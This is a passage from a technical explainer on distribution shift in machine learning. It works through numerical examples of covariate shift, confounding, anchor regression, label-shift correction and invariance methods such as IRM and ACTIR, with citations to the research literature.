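If an input occurs in the target but not in training, computing the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x) requires dividing by zero, and the training data contain no information about E[Y|X = x]. In the example Y = X², a flexible model trained on [0,1] might learn x² there and predict 1 for every larger input. It fits the training data perfectly, just as the correct function would, but its mean squared error on [1,2] is 2.53, compared with 1.34 for the misspecified line.

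An assumption about the shape of m can replace the missing data. If m is known to be quadratic, three parameters determine it everywhere. With noisy labels, the trace in the formula of Ge and colleagues is 3 for a target on [0,1] and 255 for one on [1,2]. The excess risk is 85 times as large beyond the training range, but it still falls in proportion to 1/n. This guarantee depends on the quadratic assumption, which data from [0,1] cannot verify for larger inputs.

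When environments share no inputs, as with the red and blue dots earlier, we cannot compare their average Y at the same input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore criticises the usual measures of change in Y given X as ill-defined in such cases, and proposes a replacement that remains well defined and can be estimated from finite samples.

Training environments that cover different inputs can reduce the problem, because the pooled data cover the inputs from all of them. Gong and colleagues use this idea to correct a classifier's confidence so that it matches its accuracy. They group labelled examples from several environments by similarity and fit a separate correction for each group. On a benchmark of images of everyday objects, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by almost 9 percentage points compared with methods designed for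 a single environment.

Even complete overlap may not be enough. If X is normal with mean 0 in both environments, but has variance 1 in the source and at least 2 in the target, every interval of inputs has positive probability in both. The variance of the weights is still infinite, because extreme inputs are so much rarer in the source than in the target.

### Leaving out an input

If the whole input satisfies the condition, a smaller representation need not. Let

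Y = X1 + X2 + noise,

where X1 and X2 are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the noise is independent of both. E[Y | X1, X2] is X1 + X2 whatever ρ is, so the condition holds for the whole input even if ρ changes between environments. Given X1 alone, the average of X2 is ρ·X1, and so

E[Y | X1] = (1 + ρ)·X1.

If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5 in training, the best predictor from X1 alone is 1.5·X1. If the correlation is −0.5 in a new environment, the best slope becomes 0.5. The old predictor's mean squared error, not counting the noise, rises from 0.75 to 1.75, while a predictor that uses both inputs has no error beyond the noise in either environment. X1 is a cause of Y, and its own effect on Y never changes. The relation between X1 and Y changes because, when X2 is left out, it also includes part of X2's effect, which depends on the correlation between the two inputs.

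For any representation, the average label at z is the average of m(X) over the inputs that Φ maps to z:

Eᵉ[Y | Z = z] = Eᵉ[m(X) | Z = z].

The average stays the same across environments if m has the same value for all these inputs, which sufficiency guarantees, or if every environment contains them in the same proportions. Otherwise, compressing the input can create a shift. Jiao and colleagues include this risk in their analysis because a learned representation may discard information that matters for the label. Removing information as a precaution can therefore do harm when nobody knows whether the whole input already satisfies the condition.

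### Selecting on inputs and selecting on labels

Many differences between datasets arise from how people choose the cases. Let s(x, y) be the probability that a case with input x and label y enters the dataset. By Bayes' rule, among the selected cases,

P(y | x, selected) = s(x, y)·P(y | x) / Σ s(x, y′)·P(y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. If s depends only on x, it cancels and Y given X stays the same. If it depends on y, it generally does not cancel.

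In the invented example of blurred animal pictures, 75% of those with a cow-like outline show cows. If an editor discards two thirds of these pictures at random, the share is still 75%. If the editor instead discards two thirds of the camel pictures, about 8 camels and 75 cows remain from every 100 pictures, and the share of cows rises to 90%. Selection on labels has this effect only because the labels are noisy given the input. In sharp pictures, where the outline determines the animal, discarding camels would not change the label at any given outline.

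Selection on inputs can still create misleading correlations. If the editor mostly keeps cow-like outlines on grass and camel-like outlines on sand, grass predicts cows in the selected pictures. But the background adds no information about the animal once the outline is known, so a flexible model with enough examples of every combination will ignore it. Ahuja and colleagues built a coloured-digit dataset where this kind of selection creates the misleading cue, and ERM and IRM performed similarly on it. The guarantee also requires the model's inputs to include the variables that determined the selection. If a clinic selects patients by age and then deletes age from the records, the selection may change the relation between the remaining inputs and the label.

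Some recent work applies this principle directly. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, creates artificial environments by choosing a random point among the inputs and giving nearby rows more weight. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) describes the difference between two medical studies as a product of two weights, one for the inputs and one for the label. Only the input weight cancels in the formula above. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) points out that if the chance that a patient's outcome is missing depends only on the recorded inputs, patients with complete records differ from the whole population by a covariate shift. Their average outcome may differ from the population's even though Y given X is the same.

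### How common is covariate shift in real data?

The evidence suggests that covariate shift rarely explains all of the accuracy lost between environments, at least in tabular data about people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined census and traffic data from different places and times. They compared pairs of environments on inputs that occur in both and divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in X and a part due to changes in Y given X. In 87% of the 169 pairs with a loss of more than 8 percentage points, changes in Y given X accounted for over half of the loss. Because these pairs all had large losses, the figure does not show how often Y given X changes in general.

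One of Liu and colleagues' cases resembles the example with the missing X2. A model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding a census variable for how well a person speaks English raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and left accuracy in California almost unchanged, at 81.8%. They suspect that missing variables of this kind are the main reason Y given X changes in such data.

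Covariate shift alone can also reduce accuracy substantially. When Liu and colleagues trained on mostly young Californians and tested on mostly older ones, accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and using their method, they attributed none of the loss to a change in Y given X. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, which makes their labels easy to predict.

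Distribution shifts in images probably differ from those in tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 pairs of environments in census data, argues that most shifts in image data come from changes in X because human annotators label images consistently, while tables often lack relevant variables.

Psychology experiments give a more favourable picture of tabular data. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. Adjusting for participants' age, education and other recorded traits did not fully account for the differences between sites. But when measured on a common scale, the change in outcomes given these traits was often smaller than the change in the traits themselves. Using the change in traits as an upper limit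 on the change in outcomes given traits produced reliable prediction intervals that were much shorter than worst-case ones. They restrict this conclusion to settings like theirs, where every site tries to follow the same procedure.

These findings are compatible because Jin and colleagues measure the size of each change, while Liu and colleagues measure its effect on accuracy. A good approximation to m can remain nearly optimal after a large change in the distribution of X, but even a modest change in the distribution of Y given X can make it wrong. Importance weighting does not correct this error. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang, 2026) shows this for a linear model in which a hidden common cause of X and Y makes E[Y|X] depend on the environment.

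## What if a hidden common cause links the inputs to the label?

If a confounder links the label only to a spurious feature, the true cause of the label is still a valid Z. But if the confounder also influences the true cause, E[Y|Z] can change between environments even when Z is that cause. These two cases need different remedies, but they are often conflated in discussions of confounding.

An invented example illustrates both. A model predicts a farm's crop yield Y from the amount of fertiliser X1 and a rain gauge reading X2. The hidden common cause is the weather. Each quantity is a deviation from its average, so it can be negative.

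### When only a spurious feature is confounded

Suppose farmers choose the amount of fertiliser before they know the weather. Then

Y = X1 + ε and X2 = ε + noise,

where ε is the weather's effect on the yield and the noise is the gauge's error. X1, ε and the noise are independent and normal with mean 0. The variance of ε is σ² everywhere, but the variance of the noise, τ², depends on the environment because some farms have better gauges.

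X1 carries no information about ε, so E[Y|X1, X2] = X1 + E[ε|X2]. For normal variables with mean 0, E[ε|X2] is X2 multiplied by Cov(ε, X2)/Var(X2). The covariance is σ² and the variance is σ² + τ², which gives

E[Y | X1, X2] = X1 + X2 · σ²/(σ² + τ²).

With σ² = 1, the weight on the gauge is 0.8 in the environment where τ² = 0.25 and 0.2 in the one where τ² = 4, so the whole input violates the invariance condition. But ε has mean zero at every value of X1, so E[Y|X1] = X1 in both environments and Z = X1 satisfies the condition.

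A linear model trained by ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives the gauge a weight of 0.32. Its mean squared error is 0.49 with the good gauges and 0.87 with the poor ones, compared with 1 for predicting from X1 alone. The model does worse than X1 alone once τ² exceeds 5.25, and at τ² = 100 its error is 10.7. Ignoring the gauge is therefore worthwhile only if much worse gauges might occur.

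Ahuja and colleagues use this structure as their example of confounding. They also built a version of the coloured digits in which the label noise influences the colour. For linear models, both their guarantee for IRM and Arjovsky and colleagues' original one assume that the label noise is independent of the label's causes. This assumption holds if farmers choose the fertiliser before they know the weather.

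### When the cause itself is confounded

Now suppose that farmers use more fertiliser in good weather. They also respond to a subsidy V, more strongly in some countries than in others:

X1 = aV + H and Y = X1 + H.

Here H is the weather, V and H are independent standard normal variables, and a depends on the country. One more unit of fertiliser always adds one unit of yield. The variance of X1 is a² + 1 and its covariance with H is 1, so E[H|X1] = X1/(a² + 1) and

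E[Y | X1] = (1 + 1/(a² + 1)) · X1.

The slope is 1.5 if a = 1 and 1.1 if a = 3, although the causal effect is 1 in both countries. As with the omitted input under covariate shift, the slope includes part of the missing variable's effect, and that part is smaller where the subsidy explains more of the variation in fertiliser. X1 therefore fails the invariance condition even though it causes the label.

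A predictor with slope 1.5 has a mean squared error of 0.5 if a = 1, 2.5 if a = 3 and 25.25 if a = 10. The causal slope has an error of 1 in every country, because Y − X1 = H. But it is not the best slope in any of them, so a search for one classifier that is optimal everywhere would not select it. A constant Z does satisfy the invariance condition, but its prediction of 0 has an error of a² + 4.

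The slope also shifts if the confounder itself changes, as in the linear model of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues. For example, if X = H + noise with a noise variance of 1, and Y = X + H, the slope rises from 1.5 to 1.8 when the variance of H rises from 1 to 4.

With several inputs, some combinations of them may be free of the confounder's influence. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that the best linear predictor restricted to such combinations is the same in both environments, provided that the confounder moves the inputs in directions at right angles to those combinations. Their method finds them by penalising combinations whose variances and covariances differ between labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The restricted predictor loses any part of the inputs' effect that lies outside these combinations. In their example, a model trained on rural regions of Europe has to predict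 economic output in urban ones. Urbanisation must differ between the two, but the quality of institutions may be stable.

### Fixing the residuals instead

If the training data include the subsidy, we can also use it to estimate the causal effect of fertiliser on the yield. The subsidy is an *instrument* because it affects the yield only through fertiliser and is independent of the weather. In any country where a is not zero, dividing the subsidy's covariance with the yield by its covariance with fertiliser gives the causal effect, a/a = 1.

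This works because of the *residual*, the difference between the label and its prediction. Under the invariance condition, the residual Y − m(Z) averages zero at each value of Z in every environment. In the subsidy example, the residual Y − X1 equals H. Its average given X1 is X1/(a² + 1), which varies between countries, but its average given V is zero in every country. An instrument therefore provides a similar condition, in which the residual averages zero given a variable that is not one of the predictor's inputs.

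*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the outcome of setting a cause to a chosen value is invariant. If someone sets fertiliser to x, the yield is x + H, which averages x in every country.

Valid instruments are rare, and the causal slope can be needlessly cautious if new environments differ only moderately. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, address both problems. An *anchor* A is a variable that no other variable in the model influences, such as the location or the batch in which an experiment took place. It may affect the inputs, the label or the hidden variables. Their method splits the residual into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the remainder, and minimises

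E[(remainder)²] + γ · E[(part predicted by A)²].

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. With γ = 0, it is the usual adjustment for A, which removes A's influence from the inputs and label before fitting. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental-variables solution.

If A is the environment's label, the part of the residual that A predicts is its average in each environment. A large γ pushes these averages towards zero, which is a weaker requirement than a zero average at every value of Z. A large γ also helps only if the environments differ in their average inputs. In the subsidy example, fertiliser and yield average zero in every country, so any slope gives an average residual of zero and the country label is useless as an anchor.

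### How much protection does an anchor give?

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate their method with an anchor A that is +1 or −1 with equal chance:

X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and both noises are standard normal. In a new environment, a constant shift t replaces A in the equation for X. The equations imply these mean squared errors:

| Method | Slope | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
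|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for A (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrument (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal slope has the highest error without a shift and the lowest after a large one. Anchor regression with γ = 5 minimises the largest error over all shifts up to √5, or about 2.24, in either direction. For shifts beyond about 3.5, the causal slope has a lower error than anchor regression.

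Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this kind of guarantee for linear models in general. Anchor regression minimises the worst-case risk over shifts in the directions the anchor moved the variables during training, up to √γ times the size of the shifts seen in training. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) points out that the anchor need not be available in the test data. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023), which uses the idea to generate extra training data, notes that the added robustness reduces accuracy on the training distribution.

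What the anchor affects matters because even the causal slope does not protect against every shift. In the farm example, suppose the weather improves by t everywhere. The causal slope then has an error of 1 + t², since its residual is the weather. A slope of 2 has an error of a² whatever t is, because Y − 2X1 = −aV. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal effect predicts worse than least squares for every shift of the hidden variable. Anchor regression with a large γ moves towards the slope of 2 if the training data include an anchor that affects the weather, such as the season, but towards 1 if the anchor is the subsidy.

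Comparing the coefficients at γ = 0 and as γ → ∞ can also reveal confounding. If they are the same, every γ in between gives those coefficients too. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, this agreement rules out a hidden common cause of the inputs and the label, provided that an anchor acts on every input and no correlations cancel by coincidence. In the table, the two slopes are 2 and 1, and this difference correctly indicates a confounder.

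### When is the causal function the best choice?

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend the analysis to nonlinear models. In their framework, Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ has mean zero but may depend on a hidden variable that also influences X. New environments change how X arises but not the equation for Y. The risk of any predictor g under squared loss is then

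E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ · (f(X) − g(X))].

For g = f, the first and last terms vanish, so the causal function has risk E[ξ²] in every environment. Suppose X is independent of the hidden variable in one possible environment, such as a trial that assigns fertiliser amounts at random. The last term is zero there for every g, so no predictor has a risk below E[ξ²] in that environment. A single such environment therefore makes the causal function optimal in the worst case. For linear predictors, the same holds if shifts in the inputs can be arbitrarily large in every direction.

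If shifts are limited, another predictor may have a lower worst-case risk than the causal function. Christiansen and colleagues show that the mean squared difference between any such predictor and the causal function is at most four times the variance of ξ, so the predictor can improve only slightly on the causal function when confounding is weak. They also warn that the advantage depends on specifying the possible shifts correctly. In the table, anchor regression with γ = 5 has a higher error than the causal slope at t = 5, which is outside the range this regression was designed for.

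Assuming that the equation for Y never changes is not enough for out-of-distribution generalisation. Christiansen and colleagues construct a family of linear models that produce identical training data but differ in the scale of the hidden variable, so the scale cannot be learned from those data. If a new environment sets X to a multiple of that variable, the best slope depends on the unknown scale. For any slope other than the causal one, the family includes models in which its worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case risk by an arbitrarily large amount.

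An instrument also cannot reveal the causal function at inputs that never occur in training. Christiansen and colleagues therefore propose NILE, which uses instruments to fit a nonlinear function and assumes that the function continues as a straight line outside the observed range.

### A test of IRM with a hidden confounder

Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately departed from their assumptions by including a hidden confounder in a synthetic regression experiment. They extended the chain X1 → Y → X2 so that X1 and X2 each had ten dimensions. In four of the eight setups, a ten-dimensional hidden variable H influenced X1, Y and X2 through random weights. The setups also varied in whether the learner saw the inputs directly or in a scrambled form, and whether the noise in Y or in X2 changed between environments.

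In each experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from three training environments with noise levels e of 0.2, 2 and 5. They used the environment with e = 5 to choose the strength of the penalty in IRMv1, the practical form of IRM. They compared IRM with ERM and invariant causal prediction by the squared error of the estimated weights on X1, relative to the true causal weights, and by the size of the weights on X2, which should be zero.

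IRM estimated both kinds of weights most accurately in all eight setups, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs as possible causes, so its weights on X2 were close to zero but its errors on the causal weights were large.

In the four setups with a confounder, H drives both X1 and Y, so they match the farms where the weather affects fertiliser use, with an effect of the label added. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues does not cover these setups. But the confounding is unusually mild, because the experiment's code gives H and the separate noise in X1 the same standard deviation, e. In a one-dimensional version, X1 = H + noise and Y = X1 + H + further noise. H accounts for half of the variance of X1 at every noise level, so E[Y|X1] is 1.5·X1 in all environments.

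X1 therefore satisfies the invariance condition here, although its slope is 1.5 rather than the causal value of 1. Exact invariance would count as an error on the first measure. The code divides the random weights of H by the number of inputs, which weakens the confounding and probably explains why IRM still came close to the causal weights. None of the eight setups includes confounding that, like the subsidy, changes E[Y|X1] between environments.

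## What if the inputs are effects of the label?

An effect of the label often predicts the label better than its causes do. Arjovsky and colleagues use the chain X1 → Y → X2 to illustrate the risk of relying on an effect. Y is X1 plus noise, and X2 is Y plus noise. All variables are normal with mean 0. X1 and the noise in Y each have variance σ², and the noise in X2 has variance 1. σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

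Each input is an estimate of Y. X1 misses Y by noise with variance σ², and X2 misses it by noise with variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, which gives

E[Y | X1, X2] = X1 · 1/(σ² + 1) + X2 · σ²/(σ² + 1).

| Inputs in the regression | Weights if σ² = 10 | Weights if σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| X2 alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
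| X1 alone | 1 | 1 |

Only the predictor that uses X1 alone has the same weight in both environments, so Z = X1 satisfies the invariance condition and the whole input does not. Leaving out X2 makes the error much larger as long as nothing else changes. Predicting from X1 alone gives a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while the best predictor from both inputs has an error below 1 in each.

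ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives X1 a weight of 0.06 and X2 a weight of 0.94. In a new environment where σ² is 10 but the noise in X2 has variance 100, the ERM predictor has an error of about 88, compared with 10 for X1 alone. It does worse than X1 alone whenever the noise in X2 has a variance above about 11. Minimising the larger of the two training errors does not help, because the environment with σ² = 20 always has the larger error, and the best predictor for that environment puts even more weight on X2.

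When X2 is the only input, its weight changes between environments even though the equation for X2 does not. E[X2|Y] equals Y in both environments, but the variance of Y is 20 in the first and 40 in the second. The more Y varies, the more likely it is that a high value of X2 reflects a high label and not noise. So the best prediction of a label from its effect can change across environments even if the effect always depends on the label in the same way.

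### When every input is an effect

In a purely anti-causal problem, the input contains no causes of the label. The usual example is medical diagnosis, where the label is a disease and the inputs are symptoms it causes. Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that a rule to predict only from the label's causes leaves nothing to predict from in such problems.

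The simplest assumption for such problems is *label shift*, where the label frequencies change but the distribution of X given Y does not. During an epidemic, for example, more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms. By Bayes' rule, E[Y|Z] then changes too unless Z determines the label.

If the share of +1 labels in the two-bit example falls from 50% to 10%, while X1 still disagrees with the label 25% of the time, the probability that Y = 1 given X1 = 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 have the label +1, and X1 is +1 in 75 of them. The other 900 have the label −1, and X1 is +1 in 225 of them. So X1 is +1 in 300 cases, and only 75 of those have the label +1.

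A simple correction repairs this. Let p be the share of +1 labels in training and q the share in the new environment. Taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes' rule in each environment and subtracting one equation from the other removes the ratio of P(z|Y = 1) to P(z|Y = −1), which is the same in both:

new log-odds at z = training log-odds at z + log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)).

In the example, the training odds at X1 = 1 are 3 and the overall odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the corrected odds are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, a probability of 0.25. With more than two labels, the correction multiplies each label's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

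In the new environment, the corrected predictor has a mean squared error of 0.32, while the uncorrected predictor 0.5·X1 has an error of 0.75. The uncorrected predictor does no worse than in training, because its expected error is the same for both labels, so their frequencies do not affect its overall error. But after the label shift, its error is higher than it needs to be, as the corrected predictor shows. A predictor that does much better on one label than on the other can become less accurate when the label frequencies change.

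### Estimating the new label frequencies

The correction requires q, but a new environment often supplies only unlabelled inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. One winter, it flags 5% of patients. Lipton et al. suspect that the true rate is even higher, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

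Their method uses the classifier's known error rates. Under label shift, a fixed classifier predicts +1 for the same share of truly positive cases in every environment, and likewise for truly negative ones. For the classifier that copies X1, these shares are 75% and 25%, so the share of +1 predictions in the new environment is

0.75·q + 0.25·(1 − q).

If 30% of the new cases have X1 = 1, then q must be 0.1. With more labels, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. Its coefficients come from the classifier's *confusion matrix*, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. The system has a unique solution if this matrix is invertible. Every label in the new environment must also occur in training.

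The classifier doesn't have to be unbiased or accurate, but the estimate of q is imprecise if the classifier barely distinguishes positive from negative cases. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the observed share of +1 predictions becomes an error of two points in q. If the classifier predicted +1 for 55% of positive cases and 45% of negative ones, the same one-point error would become an error of ten points in q.

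An older method finds the label frequencies that make the new inputs most likely. It starts with the training frequencies, corrects each prediction with the formula above, averages the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats. In the example, the estimates of q are 0.50, 0.40, 0.33, 0.28 and so on, down to 0.1. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that this method finds the true frequencies, given enough data, if the confusion matrix is invertible and the classifier is calibrated. Calibration means that, for example, 75% of the cases given a probability of 75% have the label. With a good calibration step, the method's mean squared error could be two to ten times lower than that of the confusion-matrix method, which ignores how confident each prediction is. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*,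 obtained better estimates than this method on two image datasets by updating the frequencies one case at a time.

All these methods depend on the assumption of label shift, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. Suppose again that the share of cases with X1 = 1 falls from 50% to 30%. Under label shift, 10% of the labels are +1, and the probability of +1 given X1 = 1 is 0.25. Under covariate shift, that probability stays at 0.75 and 40% of the labels are +1. The inputs are the same in both cases, so choosing between these answers requires knowing how the data arise.

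The set of labels may also differ. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a new dataset whose annotation standard omits one of the classes. The estimation and detection procedures tested in the study did not reveal the omission, so the information had to come from the dataset's documentation.

### Why the causal direction matters for unlabelled data

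*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) traces the difference between covariate shift and label shift to one assumption, that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect contains no information about how the cause is distributed. If X causes Y, a change in the distribution of X is then no reason to expect a change in the distribution of Y given X, as in covariate shift. If Y causes X, a change in the label frequencies is no reason to expect a change in the distribution of X given Y, as in label shift.

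The assumption also has the testable implication that *semi-supervised learning*, which adds unlabelled inputs to the training data, should not help if X causes Y. In that case, the distribution of X contains no information about Y given X. The extra inputs may help if Y causes X. For example, the inputs may form one cluster per label, and unlabelled data can show where the clusters are.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked this prediction against published results. In regression, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anti-causal datasets (p = 0.016, the smallest value their test can give with seven datasets). On nine causal datasets, they found no significant improvement (p = 0.65). In classification, a method that trains on its own predictions did not significantly help on three causal datasets but did on several anti-causal or confounded ones. The evidence supports the prediction,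 but it includes few causal datasets, and the researchers classified the datasets by their own judgement. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language data.

### When only some effects are stable

Label shift requires the distribution of the whole input given the label to stay the same across environments, which is often too much to assume. In the two-bit example, both bits can be effects of the label, but only X1 has a fixed distribution given Y. A predictor then has to correct for changes in label frequencies and also ignore X2.

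*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the strict definition of invariance that Wang and Veitch use. Let S be a spurious factor, one that should not affect the prediction, and let X(s) be the input that would have arisen if S had been s. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to S if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and replacing a comedy actor's name with a romance actor's should not change the predicted rating.

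Counterfactual invariance compares each input with an unobserved version of itself, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences that ordinary data can test. Which consequence applies depends on the causal structure. If the label causes the input, a counterfactually invariant prediction must be independent of S given Y. If the input causes the label and a confounder links S to the label, the prediction must be independent of S without conditioning on Y. In the two-bit example with S = X2, X1 passes the first test, but the product X1·X2 fails it despite satisfying the invariance condition on E[Y|Z].

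Passing the test does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose the input also contains a fair coin flip C, with values +1 and −1, that is unrelated to everything else, and a model predicts C·S, where S is also +1 or −1. This prediction is +1 half of the time whatever S and Y are, so it passes, yet changing S reverses every prediction. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves more generally that conditional independence puts no limit on how often counterfactual invariance fails.

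Veitch and colleagues found that training for the right kind of independence helped in practice. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on Amazon reviews, penalising differences in the distribution of predictions between values of S. In one anti-causal task, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about an artificial factor. Penalising differences within each label reduced the share of predictions that changed with this factor to 1.4%. A penalty that ignored the label reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions greatly reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal task, the model predicted whether a product was in the category "Clothing", and the unwanted factor was the sentiment of the review. The penalty that ignored the label made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

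Veitch and colleagues also prove that if the label causes the input, and only the non-causal association between S and Y changes, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best such predictor in the new environment. The proof requires the label frequencies to stay the same. The result compares only counterfactually invariant predictors, so another predictor may have a lower worst-case risk if some part of the input depends on both S and Y in a way that is useful in every environment.

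### Finding the unstable part without observing it

The method of Veitch and colleagues works with a single training environment but requires a record of S or a substitute for it. Jiang and Veitch instead use several environments and leave S unobserved. Their method, ACTIR, gives each input a score of the form

g(X) + Mᵉ·h(X).

The function g is the same in every environment, while the matrix Mᵉ adapts the contribution of h to environment e. Training requires g to predict well on its own and the full score to predict as well as possible in each environment. It also penalises correlation between g(X) and the adapted contribution of h among examples with the same label, because the stable and unstable parts of the input are independent given Y in the assumed causal model. Ideally, g then depends only on the stable part and h only on the unstable part.

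Jiang and Veitch first tested this on artificial data much like the two-bit example. The unstable bit agreed with the label 95% and 70% of the time in the training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. In the test environment, ERM was 10% accurate, while IRM and ACTIR both reached about 75%, the most that the stable bit allows. After seeing ten labelled examples from the test environment, ACTIR reached 89% because it could reverse the contribution of the unstable bit, while IRM, which had discarded that bit, stayed at 74%. ACTIR also outperformed IRM on coloured digits.

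The gains on real images were smaller. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, ACTIR was 77.7% accurate, compared with 70.8% for ERM and 71.6% for IRM. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it beat ERM by one to three percentage points on three of the four styles but was three points worse on sketches. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the other three styles, which all have colour, were too similar for ACTIR to identify the unstable features.

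Label frequencies were equal across environments in these experiments, but they differ across the four photographic datasets in VLCS. ACTIR was about two points better than ERM on two of those datasets and about equal on the other two. Removing unstable features can therefore help somewhat even when label frequencies change and the method doesn't correct for the change.

A later anti-causal method did better on Camelyon17. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) reports 84.4% accuracy, 19 points above the next-best method in its comparison. That margin probably exaggerates the improvement, because the next-best method scored only 65.5%, less than ERM did in Jiang and Veitch's experiment.

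### Matching the invariance to the causal structure

If the label causes the input, differences in label frequencies across environments can prevent IRM from finding the stable part of the input. Wang and Veitch show this with the two-bit example and four training environments, in which X2 is wrong between 5% and 20% of the time and the share of +1 labels ranges from 10% to 90%. The practical form of IRM then learns to predict +1 only if both bits are +1. In a test environment with balanced labels where X2 is wrong 90% of the time, this rule is correct in 42.5% of cases, while X1 alone is correct in 75%.

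Their remedy is to reweight the cases in each environment so that the label frequencies match a common reference, and then apply IRM. The resulting predictor relies mainly on X1 and very little on X2. It is still fitted to the reference frequencies, but if the representation's distribution given Y is fixed, label shift changes the risk only by changing the weight on each label. If the share of +1 labels falls from 50% to 10%, the share of −1 labels rises from 50% to 90%, so the risk can rise by a factor of at most 1.8.

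The same reweighting fails if X1 is a cause of the label. Wang and Veitch change the example so that X1 is +1 more often in some environments than in others, and the label then agrees with it 75% of the time. Ordinary IRM now finds the right predictor, but generalised IRM learns to predict 0 for every input. Given X1 = 1, the true probability of the label +1 is 75% in every environment. Reweighting to balanced labels removes this invariance, which IRM was supposed to find. The probability becomes 56% in the environment where X1 is +1 in 90% of cases and 88% in the one where it is +1 in 10% of cases. Balancing the classes, which many practitioners do routinely, therefore relies on an assumption about whether the inputs cause the label.

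Wang and Veitch's three causal structures differ in what a stable representation Z offers for prediction:

| Causal structure | What stays fixed | Is one predictor on Z optimal everywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes Z | Distribution of Z given Y | Only if the label frequencies also stay fixed |
| Z consists of the label's causes, and nothing else that changes affects the label | Distribution of Y given Z | Yes |
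| Z causes the label, and a hidden factor that changes also affects it | Distribution of Z | Not without further assumptions |

### Why no single constraint fits every shift

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence constraint is right for all the shifts they consider. In their main model, stable features C cause the label, and a spurious attribute A, such as the lighting in a photograph, can be related to the label in several ways. Two of these are enough to see the problem:

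- **A is an effect of the label** (C → Y → A). C and A are correlated because C influences A through the label. Once Y is known, C says nothing more about A. The correct constraint is independence given Y.
- **A shares a hidden cause with the label** (C → Y ← H → A). C and A are independent. Given Y they become dependent, because if C does not explain the label, H probably does, and H also affects A. The correct constraint is independence without conditioning on Y.

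A method that always enforces one of these constraints will be wrong when the other applies. This partly explains why methods that do well on one benchmark often fail on another. Kaur and colleagues therefore ask the user how each recorded attribute relates to the label and derive the constraint from the answer.

One experiment tested the effect of a wrong constraint on photographs of toys in which lighting was an effect of the toy's category. The environments also contained different toys, so the correct constraint was independence given both the label and the environment. This constraint gave 85.4% accuracy in the unseen environment. Conditioning on the label alone gave 79.7%, on the environment alone 76.2%, and on neither 72.7%. ERM reached 65.5%, so even the wrong constraints helped. Part of the benefit may come from information about the lighting, which ERM did not use.

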